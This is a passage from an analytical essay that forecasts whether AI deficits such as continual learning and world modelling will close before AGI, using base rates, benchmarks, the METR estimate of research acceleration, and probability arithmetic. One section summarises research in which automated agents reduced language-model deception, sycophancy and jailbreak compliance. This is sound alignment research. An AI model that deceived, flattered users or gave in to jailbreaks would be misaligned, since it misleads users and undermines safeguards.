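The argument that ordinary engineering could fix a deficit is weakest for world modelling. Khoja and Hiscott say only that large improvements from such engineering would not surprise them, because general progress tends to raise many abilities together. That may be right, but the scores provide no evidence for it. For continual learning, they quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who suggested that a model might update its weights while working through a long context. The idea is specific enough to try, though Amodei, as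 the head of an AI company, has an incentive to sound close to a solution.

### The case for a different kind of algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, denies that many small advances will close the remaining gaps. He argues that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that no amount of scaling, reinforcement learning or scaffolding will supply it. He says they will never, for example, found a company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help.

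Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The brain's design must be fairly simple, because it fits into a small genome. People used that one design to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. Nobody yet knows how the cortex works, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

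On this account, language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which gives them impressive abilities quickly but limits them to existing human knowledge. A language model trained on text without grammar would not create a grammatical language, but children who grow up with none to copy will, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

Byrnes guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away. But once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he thinks researchers would need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, and at most about two calendar years, to make it far better than people in nearly every field. If he is right, the persistence premise could look secure until shortly before it failed. Many deficits would then be fixed at about the same time, with no warning from trends in language model scores.

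LeCun argues that an intelligent system needs a world model, which lets it predict how the world will respond to its actions, and that training on text is a poor way to build one. As LeCun would predict, systems trained on very large amounts of text scored badly on IntPhys 2, where they could hardly tell possible events from impossible ones in short videos. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thinks the first AGIs may still use deep learning alone, whereas Marcus expects them to combine it with something else.

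Other researchers have related doubts. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, who thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to consume the entire internet. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers which technical obstacle would best explain a 2036 without superintelligence. Beren Millidge suggested that AI might master every task developers turn into a benchmark without generalising further, and that continual learning might prove extremely hard, but considered this unlikely. Charlie O'Neill wondered how far transformers with reinforcement learning are from the best learner a chip could run.

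### Replies to the new-paradigm argument

The brain shows that another algorithm exists, but not that AI needs it. Birds, similarly, prove that flapping wings work.

The claim that language models can't go beyond existing human knowledge has also become harder to defend over the past year. Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why nobody had yet found the core of intelligence. It was still unproven despite a $1 million prize, because some problems are just hard. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. The comparison still supports Byrnes in one way, since the problem went unsolved for 167 years and was then solved suddenly. But a system built on a language model helped to produce knowledge that no human text contained, which is hard to reconcile with such a ceiling. Running a company for years is a very different task, though, and a proof checker can't help with it.

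Another reply is that the new paradigm may arrive gradually, not in the sudden jump that Byrnes expects. Engineers usually build a poor version of a technology before a good one. A clumsy brain-like algorithm might do useful work in a huge data centre years before anyone could run an efficient version on the single gaming processor that Byrnes thinks would be enough. Developers might also combine it with a language model. The new paradigm would then show up as a series of visible improvements. Byrnes answers that slow progress would require a bottleneck that hundreds of person-years of work couldn't remove, and he can't think of one.

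Astral Codex Ten argues that laboratories have little reason to bet on new paradigms while scaling still produces results, and that if scaling stopped working, they would spend a few confused months testing existing proposals before progress resumed. This assumes that one of those proposals works. LeCun's ideas might, since people are already developing them. But a few months seems far too short if the fix requires an algorithm that nobody has discovered.

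Near-chance scores on IntPhys 2 are weak evidence that the deficit will take a long time to fix. Scores on obfuscated Blocksworld were also close to zero until o1-preview was released. Other deficits, such as vulnerability to adversarial examples, last much longer.

### What surveys of researchers can add

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mainly AI researchers, for a report it published in March 2025. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

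This result, which sceptics often cite, is little evidence for or against the persistence premise. Khoja and Hiscott would belong to the 76% because they think continual learning needs a breakthrough, yet Khoja expects AGI within a few years. Byrnes would belong to it too. The question gave no date and didn't separate people who think one more advance like o1 would be enough from people who expect to wait for one as big as the transformer. Respondents also answered before the mathematical results of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

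A more useful survey would cover one specific deficit and define what counts as fixing it. Respondents would estimate how likely it is that each size of advance is necessary, and how likely the deficit is to be fixed by a given year. Their answers could go directly into the table of weights above.

### Signs that a fix is near or far

Without such a survey, a forecaster has to choose the weights from what is known about the deficit.

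| Feature | Suggests little research | Suggests a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Partial solutions | A fix already works for one developer or in one setting | Every method scores near zero, or fixes keep failing in new settings |
| Measurement | A cheap test gives an answer within hours | Nobody agrees on a test, or results take months |
| Past effort | Few people have tried | Many able people have tried for years |
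| Money | Customers will pay for a fix | A fix earns little, or makes the product worse in other ways |

Image composition looked promising on all four counts in 2022. DALL-E 2 could already draw the right objects, anyone could check a picture in seconds, the field was young, and customers wanted pictures that matched their descriptions. The deficit in the bet was fixed within three years.

Researchers can automatically measure how often adversarial examples fool a model, and companies have good reason to want secure systems, but thirteen years of work have not produced a general defence. A long record of serious, well-funded attempts that failed should therefore count for more than a good test or a large market. A short record is harder to interpret, because people may have ignored the problem as either unimportant or hopeless.

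These signs are untested as a forecasting formula. They partly summarise the same dozen cases they seem to explain, so only new cases can show whether they predict anything.

### How AI assistance changes the rate

AI now does some of the research that closes deficits. If it makes that research s times as fast, t years of work achieve what s × t years used to, and the chance of closure becomes 1 − e^(−hst). At the historical rate of 11% a year, the chance of closure within five years changes as follows:

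| Pace of research | Chance of closure within five years |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 42% |
| 1.4 times | 54% |
| 2 times | 67% |
| 3 times | 81% |

The best estimate of the current pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

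When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. A forecaster who doesn't know which company will fix a deficit should probably start closer to 1.4 than to 2.

The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up also limit the gain. Schulman, the third researcher in Patel's discussion and a co-founder of OpenAI, said that a model can write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times as productive. Models' weak judgement and difficulty checking their own work still hold researchers back. If AI did half of a project's work 100 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the project would go only about twice as fast.

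### An experiment on ten measurable failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI agents can fix ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Each agent, built with Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the scores and tried again. It also had to preserve most of the model's general ability.

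Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. In one run on deception, Claude made more than 150 attempts and closed 82% of the gap. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. The agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours on average, and starting the agents from those ideas didn't help. But each person submitted one proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents could keep adjusting theirs. Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison. The experiment shows that rapid trial and error beats a single good guess, but it doesn't show that the agents are better researchers.

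Success on small models may not carry over to large ones. *Anthropic's Claude AARs Hit 0.97 PGR in Lab, Fail on Production Models* (gentic.news, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on small models. Their winning method produced no statistically significant improvement in a production version of Claude. The newer study, by Chen and colleagues, is more encouraging. An agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, and the trained model's scores on the ten failures approached those of the released model.

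### Why ill-defined deficits may not benefit as much

Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public benchmarks already measured them, so an agent could learn within an hour whether an idea had worked, without relying on anyone's opinion. For a deficit such as poor research judgement, somebody first has to decide what counts as an improvement. If they choose a bad measure, 150 attempts will produce a system that is very good at something other than research judgement.

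Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes empirical research, which means running experiments towards a given aim, from conceptual research, which means working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Current AI is clearly suited to empirical research. Conceptual research depends more on judgement, and the best models have so far done little better than chance at predicting which research proposals experts would prefer.

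Slow feedback is another obstacle. At 30 minutes each, 150 training runs take about 75 hours. If a test required watching a system learn a job over three months, 150 attempts in sequence would take more than 37 years. Laboratories could run many at once, but then researchers couldn't use the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones.

The experiment supports a higher closure rate for deficits that need business-as-usual research and already have a quick, trustworthy test. The evidence is weaker for standard breakthroughs, though the mathematical discoveries of 2026 show that AI can contribute large new ideas where a computer can check the result. As a guess, a forecaster might double the rate for a deficit with a good benchmark and raise it by a quarter for one that nobody can measure, which would be better than using the same multiplier for both.

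### Forecasts that depend on AI research

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects AI assistance to matter far more than this. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

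The METR report was their largest reason. From it they estimate that AI currently makes progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. The most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that rate by November. Their methods now give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. One method assumes that progress continues at its recent rate, with no further acceleration, and still predicts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

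The main objection to these forecasts is that they rely heavily on evidence outsiders can't examine. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's estimate of acceleration also covers only one company and well-specified tasks. Several of the forecasting methods use this estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Two others use Anthropic's own figures on automation and employees' reports of how much AI helps them. These sources don't depend on METR but may be too optimistic, as Lifland and colleagues acknowledge about the employees' reports.

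The forecasts have also been unstable. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Three months later they revised them sharply. A large surprise is a good reason to make a large revision, but also to keep the new range wide.

These forecasts can greatly change the estimated probability that a deficit will close. Suppose a deficit has an 85% chance of closing by the end of 2029 if a superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of 2027, and a 28% chance, based on the historical rate, if one doesn't. A forecaster who thinks such a researcher has a 50% chance of arriving by then should estimate 57%, and one who thinks the chance is 15% should estimate 37%.

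That calculation is wrong if an AI would need the missing ability before it could replace human researchers. If continual learning is such an ability, for example, people would have to solve it first with the help of weaker AI, so the forecaster should use the smaller speed-up that weaker AI provides.

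## Combining the evidence: the case of continual learning

Continual learning means improving through experience while keeping useful earlier abilities. According to the forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, researchers often name it first when asked what AGI still needs. It is a good worked example because the problem is old, several groups built benchmarks for it in 2026, and well-informed people have published conflicting forecasts.

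### Why new training erases old abilities

A developer can add knowledge to a model by training it further, but this often damages the knowledge it already has. A network with only two weights shows why. Suppose it answers question A with the sum of its weights and question B with the first weight alone, and the correct answers are 2 and 3. After training on A, both weights are 1. Training on B then raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second unchanged, because the second has no effect on B. The network now answers A with 4 instead of 2.

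Weights of 3 and −1 would answer both questions correctly, so the network has room for both, but training on B alone leaves the second weight unchanged. In a large model each weight contributes to many abilities, and the same process causes the catastrophic forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989.

Partial remedies exist. Training on A and B together would find 3 and −1, and mixing old examples with new ones reduces forgetting in large models too, but requires repeating old work. Another method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article from the news site Transformer, compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for adjusting recipes but won't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Protecting the old weights too strictly leaves a model hardly able to learn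 anything new.

### Three standards of closure

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes a learner as a set of weights θ plus other stored information s, such as notes. Experience e can change either or both:

(new θ, new s) = U(θ, s, e)

Here U is whatever procedure does the learning. A system that only rewrites its notes therefore counts as learning. The standards below also allow any method, and differ in what the learning has to achieve:

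- **Keeping facts between sessions.** A user gives an agent facts in one session and the software shuts it down. In later sessions the agent correctly uses at least 90% of those facts when they matter.
- **Improving at a job over weeks.** After a month of simulated work, an agent that keeps its experience closes at least half of the gap between the score of an identical agent without that experience and the maximum score, on average across several unfamiliar jobs.
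- **Learning as efficiently as a person.** In any white-collar job, an AI system understands the employer's preferences and business after six months as well as a person who started on the same day.

Other thresholds would be reasonable, but a forecaster has to use the same ones throughout. A system that learned like a good employee would also remember facts and improve over weeks, so each threshold on the list has to have a lower probability of closure than the one above it.

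### Forecasts from June 2025 to October 2026

In June 2025 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called the lack of continual learning a huge problem. He had spent more than a hundred hours building language model tools for his podcast and found that they were mediocre at tasks such as tidying transcripts and did not improve with practice. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written advice. Even so, he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. The standard of human efficiency above is based on his description.

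Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that he put even odds on this by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research first. Greenblatt said that current systems differ from people only in degree. In his view, they are worse at judging whether their own work went well and learn less from each example, but they were improving at both.

Anthropic's researchers were more optimistic. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei as saying in August 2025 that continual learning was probably "not as difficult as it seems". It also quotes a prediction by Sholto Douglas, a prominent researcher at the company, that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, though Douglas did not define "satisfying".

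In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He thought it would be real progress, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years, until about 2031 to 2036. He noted that laboratories were paying for custom training in skills such as using a web browser or building spreadsheets. Most of that spending would make little sense if they expected models to learn such skills on the job soon. This is fair evidence about what the laboratories believed, though Patel granted that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately.

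Patel also rejected Kokotajlo's route because he found it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover the algorithm that people have sought for decades. The mathematical results of 2026 weaken this objection, since models without continual learning helped solve problems that people had failed to solve for even longer.

Steven Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text. If he is right, there is a different obstacle. Text records what an expert wrote, but not how years of practice changed the expert's brain, so a model could imitate the expert very well without acquiring the process that makes experts. The best reply is that GPT-3 learned to pick up tasks from examples in its prompt, even though OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Imitation can evidently produce some ability to learn, but it is unknown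 whether that ability can extend from one prompt to six months of work.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed discussed their new company, Oak Lab, in Sequoia Capital's October 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent will always need to update its approximations of the world. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. But he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps a network able to learn by repeatedly resetting a few of its little-used units.

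Solving forgetting would remove one obstacle to learning like a person, but an agent would still have to decide what to learn and learn it from few examples. Sutton and Javed also have a company to promote.

### Notes and long context as a substitute

An agent may not need to change its weights if it can write good notes. At the end of a task, it can store short reminders that stay in its context and longer documents that it can look up. If an agent with a million-token context window reserves half of it for the current task and adds 2,000 tokens of reminders a day, the other half will last 250 working days, or about a year. By then, a newer model will probably be available that can inherit the notes and condense them.

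Some people think this will be enough. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, doubts even the saxophone comparison, because a teacher of language models can give hundreds of thousands of words of advice, build tools, and return the same student to an earlier point as often as necessary.

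Patel's strongest evidence against notes is that they lose information. Patel reports that Claude Code, a coding agent, would often undo its own earlier improvements because its summary had left out the reasons for them. Mowshowitz suggests writing the reasons into the code as comments, as a human programmer would. That should work for reasons someone can state, but it helps less with an editor's feel for which clip an audience will enjoy.

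Agents that learn by keeping notes can also have a problem similar to forgetting. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent repaired code and stored the lessons it learned. Across 27 randomised sequences of tasks, an agent that kept separate lessons for each type of task scored 0.063 higher than one that used all its lessons everywhere, and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory. Sharing lessons across all tasks was therefore slightly worse than learning nothing, because advice that suited one type of task harmed performance on others. Keeping the lessons separate fixed this without changing the model's weights.

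Keeping notes may ultimately improve a model less than changing its weights can. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that a model working from its context probably recombines concepts it already has, whereas training can create new ones. Parth Asawa, who led work on a continual learning benchmark, makes a similar bet. Jessy Lin and Dan Biderman, the founders of the start-up Engram, argue in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that companies rely heavily on filling the context and train models too little on their own material.

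### What systems could do by late 2026

Notes already work fairly well for keeping facts between sessions. *MetaClaw* (2026) introduced a test that simulates 30 workdays, with 346 questions and with corrections from the user along the way. *SCLATE* (2026) reports results on it for ten models. Every kind of memory improved every model's score. Adding a specialised memory system to the agent's built-in notes helped less reliably, lowering the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. *SCLATE* also includes tests in which the software stops the agent between sessions and, in the last session, asks about facts from earlier ones, as this standard requires.

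Improvement at a job is harder to measure, because a strong model may do well without learning anything. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, handle this by running each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start on every problem. They then calculate:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

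If a system scores 40 without experience and 55 with it, and the maximum is 100, it has gained 15 of the 60 points still available, or 25%. In one of the six tasks, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names. It scores higher if it uses fewer queries, so remembering what the names mean helps. Halfway through, the tables change, and some of what it has learned becomes wrong.

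Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain in June 2026, 25.4%, with its whole history kept in context. It gained 18.2% with a notepad instead. The most expensive memory system gained 8.6% and cost about twice as much as the best setup. Mem0, a dedicated memory system, matched plain context when both used GPT-5.4, so Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that plain context beats such systems is slightly too strong. Sonnet 4.6 with plain context learned to predict sales and map radio channels, but hardly improved at poker, working in an unfamiliar codebase or comparing medical studies. Some agents stuck to early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong.

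A gain of 25% is measured against the best possible score, which even a brilliant employee would miss because they would need a few queries to understand an unfamiliar database. It therefore doesn't mean that the system learned a quarter as well as a person. The exact ranking also isn't very stable. On the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the winner scores 24.1%, the same as Claude Code with the same model.

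*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL, a benchmark by Shu and colleagues that covers coding, research and reasoning about language. It compares ordinary sequences of tasks with sequences designed so that parts of earlier solutions are useful later. Memory designs differed clearly only in the designed sequences. In the ordinary ones, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made agents worse. Real work probably falls between the two.

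*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is closer to an actual job. Each of its 120 tasks has five linked assignments, such as comparing two versions of a processor design and later writing customers a notice about its bugs. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, completed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks when it could revise each failed assignment once.

Those results look worse than they are. After a final failure, the exam counts every later assignment in that task as failed, and Opus 5 passed about 76% of the assignments it reached. Passing also requires meeting every item on a checklist that averages 27 items. If the automated grader wrongly failed 1% of correct items at random, it would reject about 24% of flawless submissions.

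The exam has a more serious weakness as a measure of learning. It did not include a run in which the agent started each task without its earlier experience, so nobody can tell how much that experience helped. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends comparing runs with and without earlier experience and states that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments.

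Newer models probably do better than these figures suggest. Snorkel AI reports that Anthropic's Fable beat systems built on Opus and Sonnet on *Continual Learning Bench*. In June, Anthropic reported that keeping files improved Fable 5's results in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. That result covers only one game, which Anthropic chose, but it suggests that ordinary model development is making models better at taking notes.

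Experiments with models that update their own weights are still small. Google's Titans design adds a memory network that updates its weights when the input is surprising. A successor, Hope, has parts that learn at different speeds. In one experiment, models learned two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. An ordinary model lost its Manchu when it learned Kalamang, but one with Hope's memory, which learned at three speeds, kept nearly all of it. The largest Hope model had 1.3 billion parameters, and a related experiment modified an existing model with 8 billion. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. The method would also be expensive to run, because a company can serve many users at once only if they share the same weights.

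With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas's forecast for the year has probably failed if the standard is improving at a job over weeks, and almost certainly failed if the standard is human efficiency. It may well have succeeded if keeping facts between sessions is satisfying enough. Patel's more modest forecast looks better, since laboratories made progress and Anthropic used a continual-learning benchmark to demonstrate it.

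### Averaging over the size of advance

The weighted average over sizes of advance also works for continual learning. The earlier estimates of the chance of a fix within three years were 80% if it needs only business-as-usual research, 40% if it needs a standard breakthrough and 10% if it needs a paradigm shift. If AI makes research 1.4 times as fast, the two years to the end of 2028 equal 2.8 years at the original pace, so the three-year estimates can be used for that date. The four years to the end of 2030 equal 5.6 years, which raises the chances to 95%, 61% and 18%. These round to 90%, 60% and 20%, with the business-as-usual figure lowered slightly out of caution.

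Improving at a job over weeks might get weights of 50%, 35% and 15%. Half of the weight goes to business-as-usual research because notes already help and newer models use them better. Mowshowitz thinks the fix may need a technique about as important as the one behind reasoning models, which supports a substantial weight on a standard breakthrough. The remaining 15% allows for Byrnes or Sutton being right. By the end of 2030:

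P(closure) = 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.69

The table repeats this for each standard, with the weights in the order business-as-usual research, standard breakthrough, paradigm shift. For the standard of keeping facts, the chance with business-as-usual research is 95% by 2028 and 98% by 2030, because products already do most of what the standard requires.

| Standard | Sceptic's weights | Central weights | Optimist's weights | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
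|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping facts between sessions | 75, 20, 5 | 90, 8, 2 | 98, 2, 0 | 89% (80–94%) | 93% (87–97%) |
| Improving at a job over weeks | 25, 35, 40 | 50, 35, 15 | 70, 25, 5 | 56% (38–67%) | 69% (52–79%) |
| Learning as efficiently as a person | 0, 10, 90 | 5, 25, 70 | 20, 40, 40 | 21% (13–36%) | 34% (24–50%) |

All of these inputs are judgements, and the ranges are too narrow because they reflect disagreement about the weights but not about the chances of each advance. As a rough check, the central estimate for human efficiency implies a 46% chance by the end of 2032 if the yearly rate stays constant, which is close to Patel's original even odds. Kokotajlo's even odds by the end of 2028 fall outside the range because he expected AI to speed up research by much more than 1.4 times.

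The choice of standard matters most. It changes the central estimate for the end of 2030 by 59 points, while moving the deadline from 2028 to 2030 adds at most 13. For improvement at a job, the weights matter next most. Moving 10 points of weight from business-as-usual research to a paradigm shift lowers the result by 7 points, but halving the chance of a paradigm shift lowers it by only 1.5. For human efficiency, the chance of a paradigm shift matters more than the weights. Doubling that chance by 2030, from 20% to 40%, would raise the estimate by 14 points, so the most useful question to debate for that standard is how often new paradigms arrive.

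### Three errors in combining the evidence

Forecasters should multiply the failure chances of different routes to a fix only if the routes are independent. Suppose a forecaster gives better notes a 40% chance of meeting the job standard by some date, a new training method 40%, and changing the model's weights 30%. If these were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 75%.

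But the routes can all fail for the same reason. An agent has to recognise which experiences are worth learning from, whether it stores the lesson in a file or in its weights. Suppose there is an even chance that this is easy. If it is, the three routes have a 70%, 70% and 50% chance of success, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each route's average chance is the same as before, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 96% in the easy case and 27% in the hard one, which averages to 61%. Treating the routes as independent added 14 points to the estimate. Weighting sizes of advance avoids this error because each weight is the chance that a given size is the smallest that would be enough, and only one size can be the smallest.

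Forecasters also count the same evidence twice. Amodei and Douglas work for the same company and probably saw many of the same internal results. Suppose a forecaster starts at 36% and thinks such optimism is twice as likely if the deficit will close as if it won't. Counting that optimism once raises the estimate to 53%, but counting each statement separately raises it to 69%. In the estimate above, the speed of AI-assisted research already stretched two years to 2.8, and the success of notes helped to justify the 50% weight on business-as-usual research, so neither can also serve as a separate reason for optimism.

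Mixing standards for what counts as a fix causes the largest errors. An optimist may see that agents remember a user's preferences, conclude that continual learning is nearly fixed, and predict AI employees who grow into their jobs. This treats an outcome with a 34% chance as if it had a 93% chance. Sceptics make the opposite error when they argue that agents won't get better at a particular job over a month because they lack human-like learning. Averaging published forecasts can hide the same error, since the dates for Douglas's "satisfying" solution and Patel's human level may be a decade apart even if the two agree about the technology.

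### Weighing the base rate against the details

The 69% estimate relies on details of this case, and people easily find details that support what they already believe. Past AI deficits were fixed at a rate of about 11% a year, which gives a 36% chance over four years. A forecaster can combine the two estimates by averaging their log-odds, which are 0.80 for 69% and −0.58 for 36%. The average is 0.11, which corresponds to a probability of 53%.

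Weighting the base rate and the detailed estimate equally is a reasonable default because nobody has checked how accurate such detailed estimates tend to be. A good benchmark and a partial solution justify more weight on the detailed estimate, and giving it two-thirds of the weight produces 58%. But the base rate depends on the starting date. Counting from 2020 and allowing for the deficit's age lowers it from 36% to 21%, and equal weights then give 43%. The two estimates also share some evidence, because OpenAI's first reasoning models appear both among the past closures and in the estimated rate of standard breakthroughs. A probability of about 50% seems fair for AI improving at a job by the end of 2030.

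Learning any white-collar job as efficiently as a human needs a different base rate, because AI fails that standard if there is even one job it can't learn. Winograd schemas, resistance to adversarial examples and driving anywhere were past deficits with similarly strict standards. One of the three was fixed in a combined 32 deficit-years, which implies a 12% chance over four years. Averaging the log-odds of 12% and 34% gives about 21%. Three cases are very few, and a forecaster who chose them after seeing the outcomes should be suspicious of them, but their slow pace is still a good reason to go below 34%.

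### What should change the estimate in 2027

A forecaster should decide in advance how much each possible result would change the estimate, since almost any result can seem to confirm it afterwards. The table starts from 50% for improving at a job and 20% for human efficiency, both by the end of 2030. Each new figure comes from a guess about how much more or less likely the observation would be if the deficit were going to close by then than if it were not.

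| Observation by the end of 2027 | Improving at a job | Human efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A system reaches a 50% gain on the existing tasks of *Continual Learning Bench* | 80% | 27% |
| A company sells a model that changes its weights through months of a customer's work and keeps its older skills | 75% | 43% |
| On *Continual Learning Exam*, keeping experience adds at least 10 points compared with resetting it | 67% | 23% |
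| A company announces "continual learning" with no reset comparison | 52% | 21% |
| Several new leading models appear, but the best gain stays below 35% | 29% | 15% |

The 50% gain doesn't settle the job question because the existing tasks are public and each contains only tens of problems, while the standard requires unfamiliar jobs and a month of simulated work. A model that safely changes its weights would matter most for human efficiency, since it would remove much of the doubt about whether a paradigm shift is necessary.

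An estimate should also fall when possible good news doesn't arrive. Suppose a forecaster at 50% sees a 25% chance that a company will sell a model in 2027 whose weights change during use, and would move to 75% if that happened. If it doesn't happen, the estimate has to fall to about 42%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average 50%. A forecaster who plans to rise to 75% on success and stay at 50% otherwise should already be at about 56%.

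## Combining the closure probability with the necessity premise

If AI has a 50% chance of learning to improve at a job by the end of 2030, it also has a 50% chance of still lacking that ability. That isn't a 50% chance that the lack will prevent AGI, because AGI may not require the ability. A deficit blocks an outcome by date T only if the outcome requires the ability and no system has it by then. The probability of both is:

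P(blocked by T) = P(necessary) × P(still open at T, given necessary)

If there is a 60% chance that AGI requires the ability, and a 50% chance that the deficit is still open in that case, there is a 30% chance that the deficit blocks AGI. The 60% is only an example, and a real figure would have to come from an argument about the outcome itself.

The second factor is conditional because the same facts often bear on both premises. Suppose a forecaster can't tell whether learning on the job is a deep ability that supports many others or just a convenience, and gives each view an even chance. If it is deep, it is 90% likely to be necessary, and the deficit is 70% likely to stay open. If it is a convenience, the figures are 30% and 20%. Multiplying the averages, 60% and 45%, gives 27%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9 × 0.7 and 0.3 × 0.2, which is 34.5%, because a deep ability is both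 more likely to be necessary and harder to build. The link can also weaken the sceptic's case, because developers will probably spend more on an ability once they realise that AGI depends on it.

The result limits the probability of the outcome but doesn't determine it. A 30% chance of a block means that AGI has at most a 70% chance of arriving by T, and other obstacles may make the true figure much lower:

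P(outcome by T) = (1 − P(blocked by T)) × P(outcome by T, given no block)

If the chance of AGI is 40% when this deficit doesn't block it, the overall chance is 28%. Completely refuting the missing-ingredient argument would raise the overall chance to about 40%, which is still far from showing that AGI is near.

### How definitions tie the premises together

Planning can mean something narrow, such as solving disguised block puzzles without tools, or something broad, such as running months of unfamiliar work as well as a competent manager. Illustrative figures for the two might be:

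| Definition | Necessary | Still open at T, given necessary | Blocked by T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Broad | 90% | 60% | 54% |

Sceptics are mistaken when they infer a block from a failure on the puzzles, because only the broad deficit could justify that inference. Optimists also confuse the two deficits when they declare planning fixed because a new model solves the puzzles, which removes only the 3%. Multiplying numbers from different rows is also a mistake, since the broad definition's 90% times the narrow definition's 10% gives 9%, which describes neither deficit.

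A narrow fix is usually only weak evidence about the broad deficit, because most people expected it. Suppose the puzzles are solved by T in 98% of the cases where broad planning is also fixed, and in 85% of the cases where it isn't. Seeing the puzzles solved then lowers the chance that the broad deficit stays open from 60% to about 57%. If they unexpectedly remained unsolved at T, the chance would instead rise to about 92%.

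The figures in the table make sense only because a system could plan well without solving the puzzles unaided, for example by calling a planning program. But when one standard is a stricter version of another, an outcome that requires the strict version also requires the lenient one, so the strict version can't be more likely to be necessary. For continual learning, the chance that the deficit stays open until the end of 2030 is about 7% if the standard is keeping facts, 50% if it is improving at a job and 80% if it is human efficiency. If the chances that these standards are necessary were 90%, 60% and 20%, the chances of a block would be about 6%, 30% and 16%. The middle standard would then be the sceptic's best case, because human efficiency is harder to reach but less likely to be necessary.

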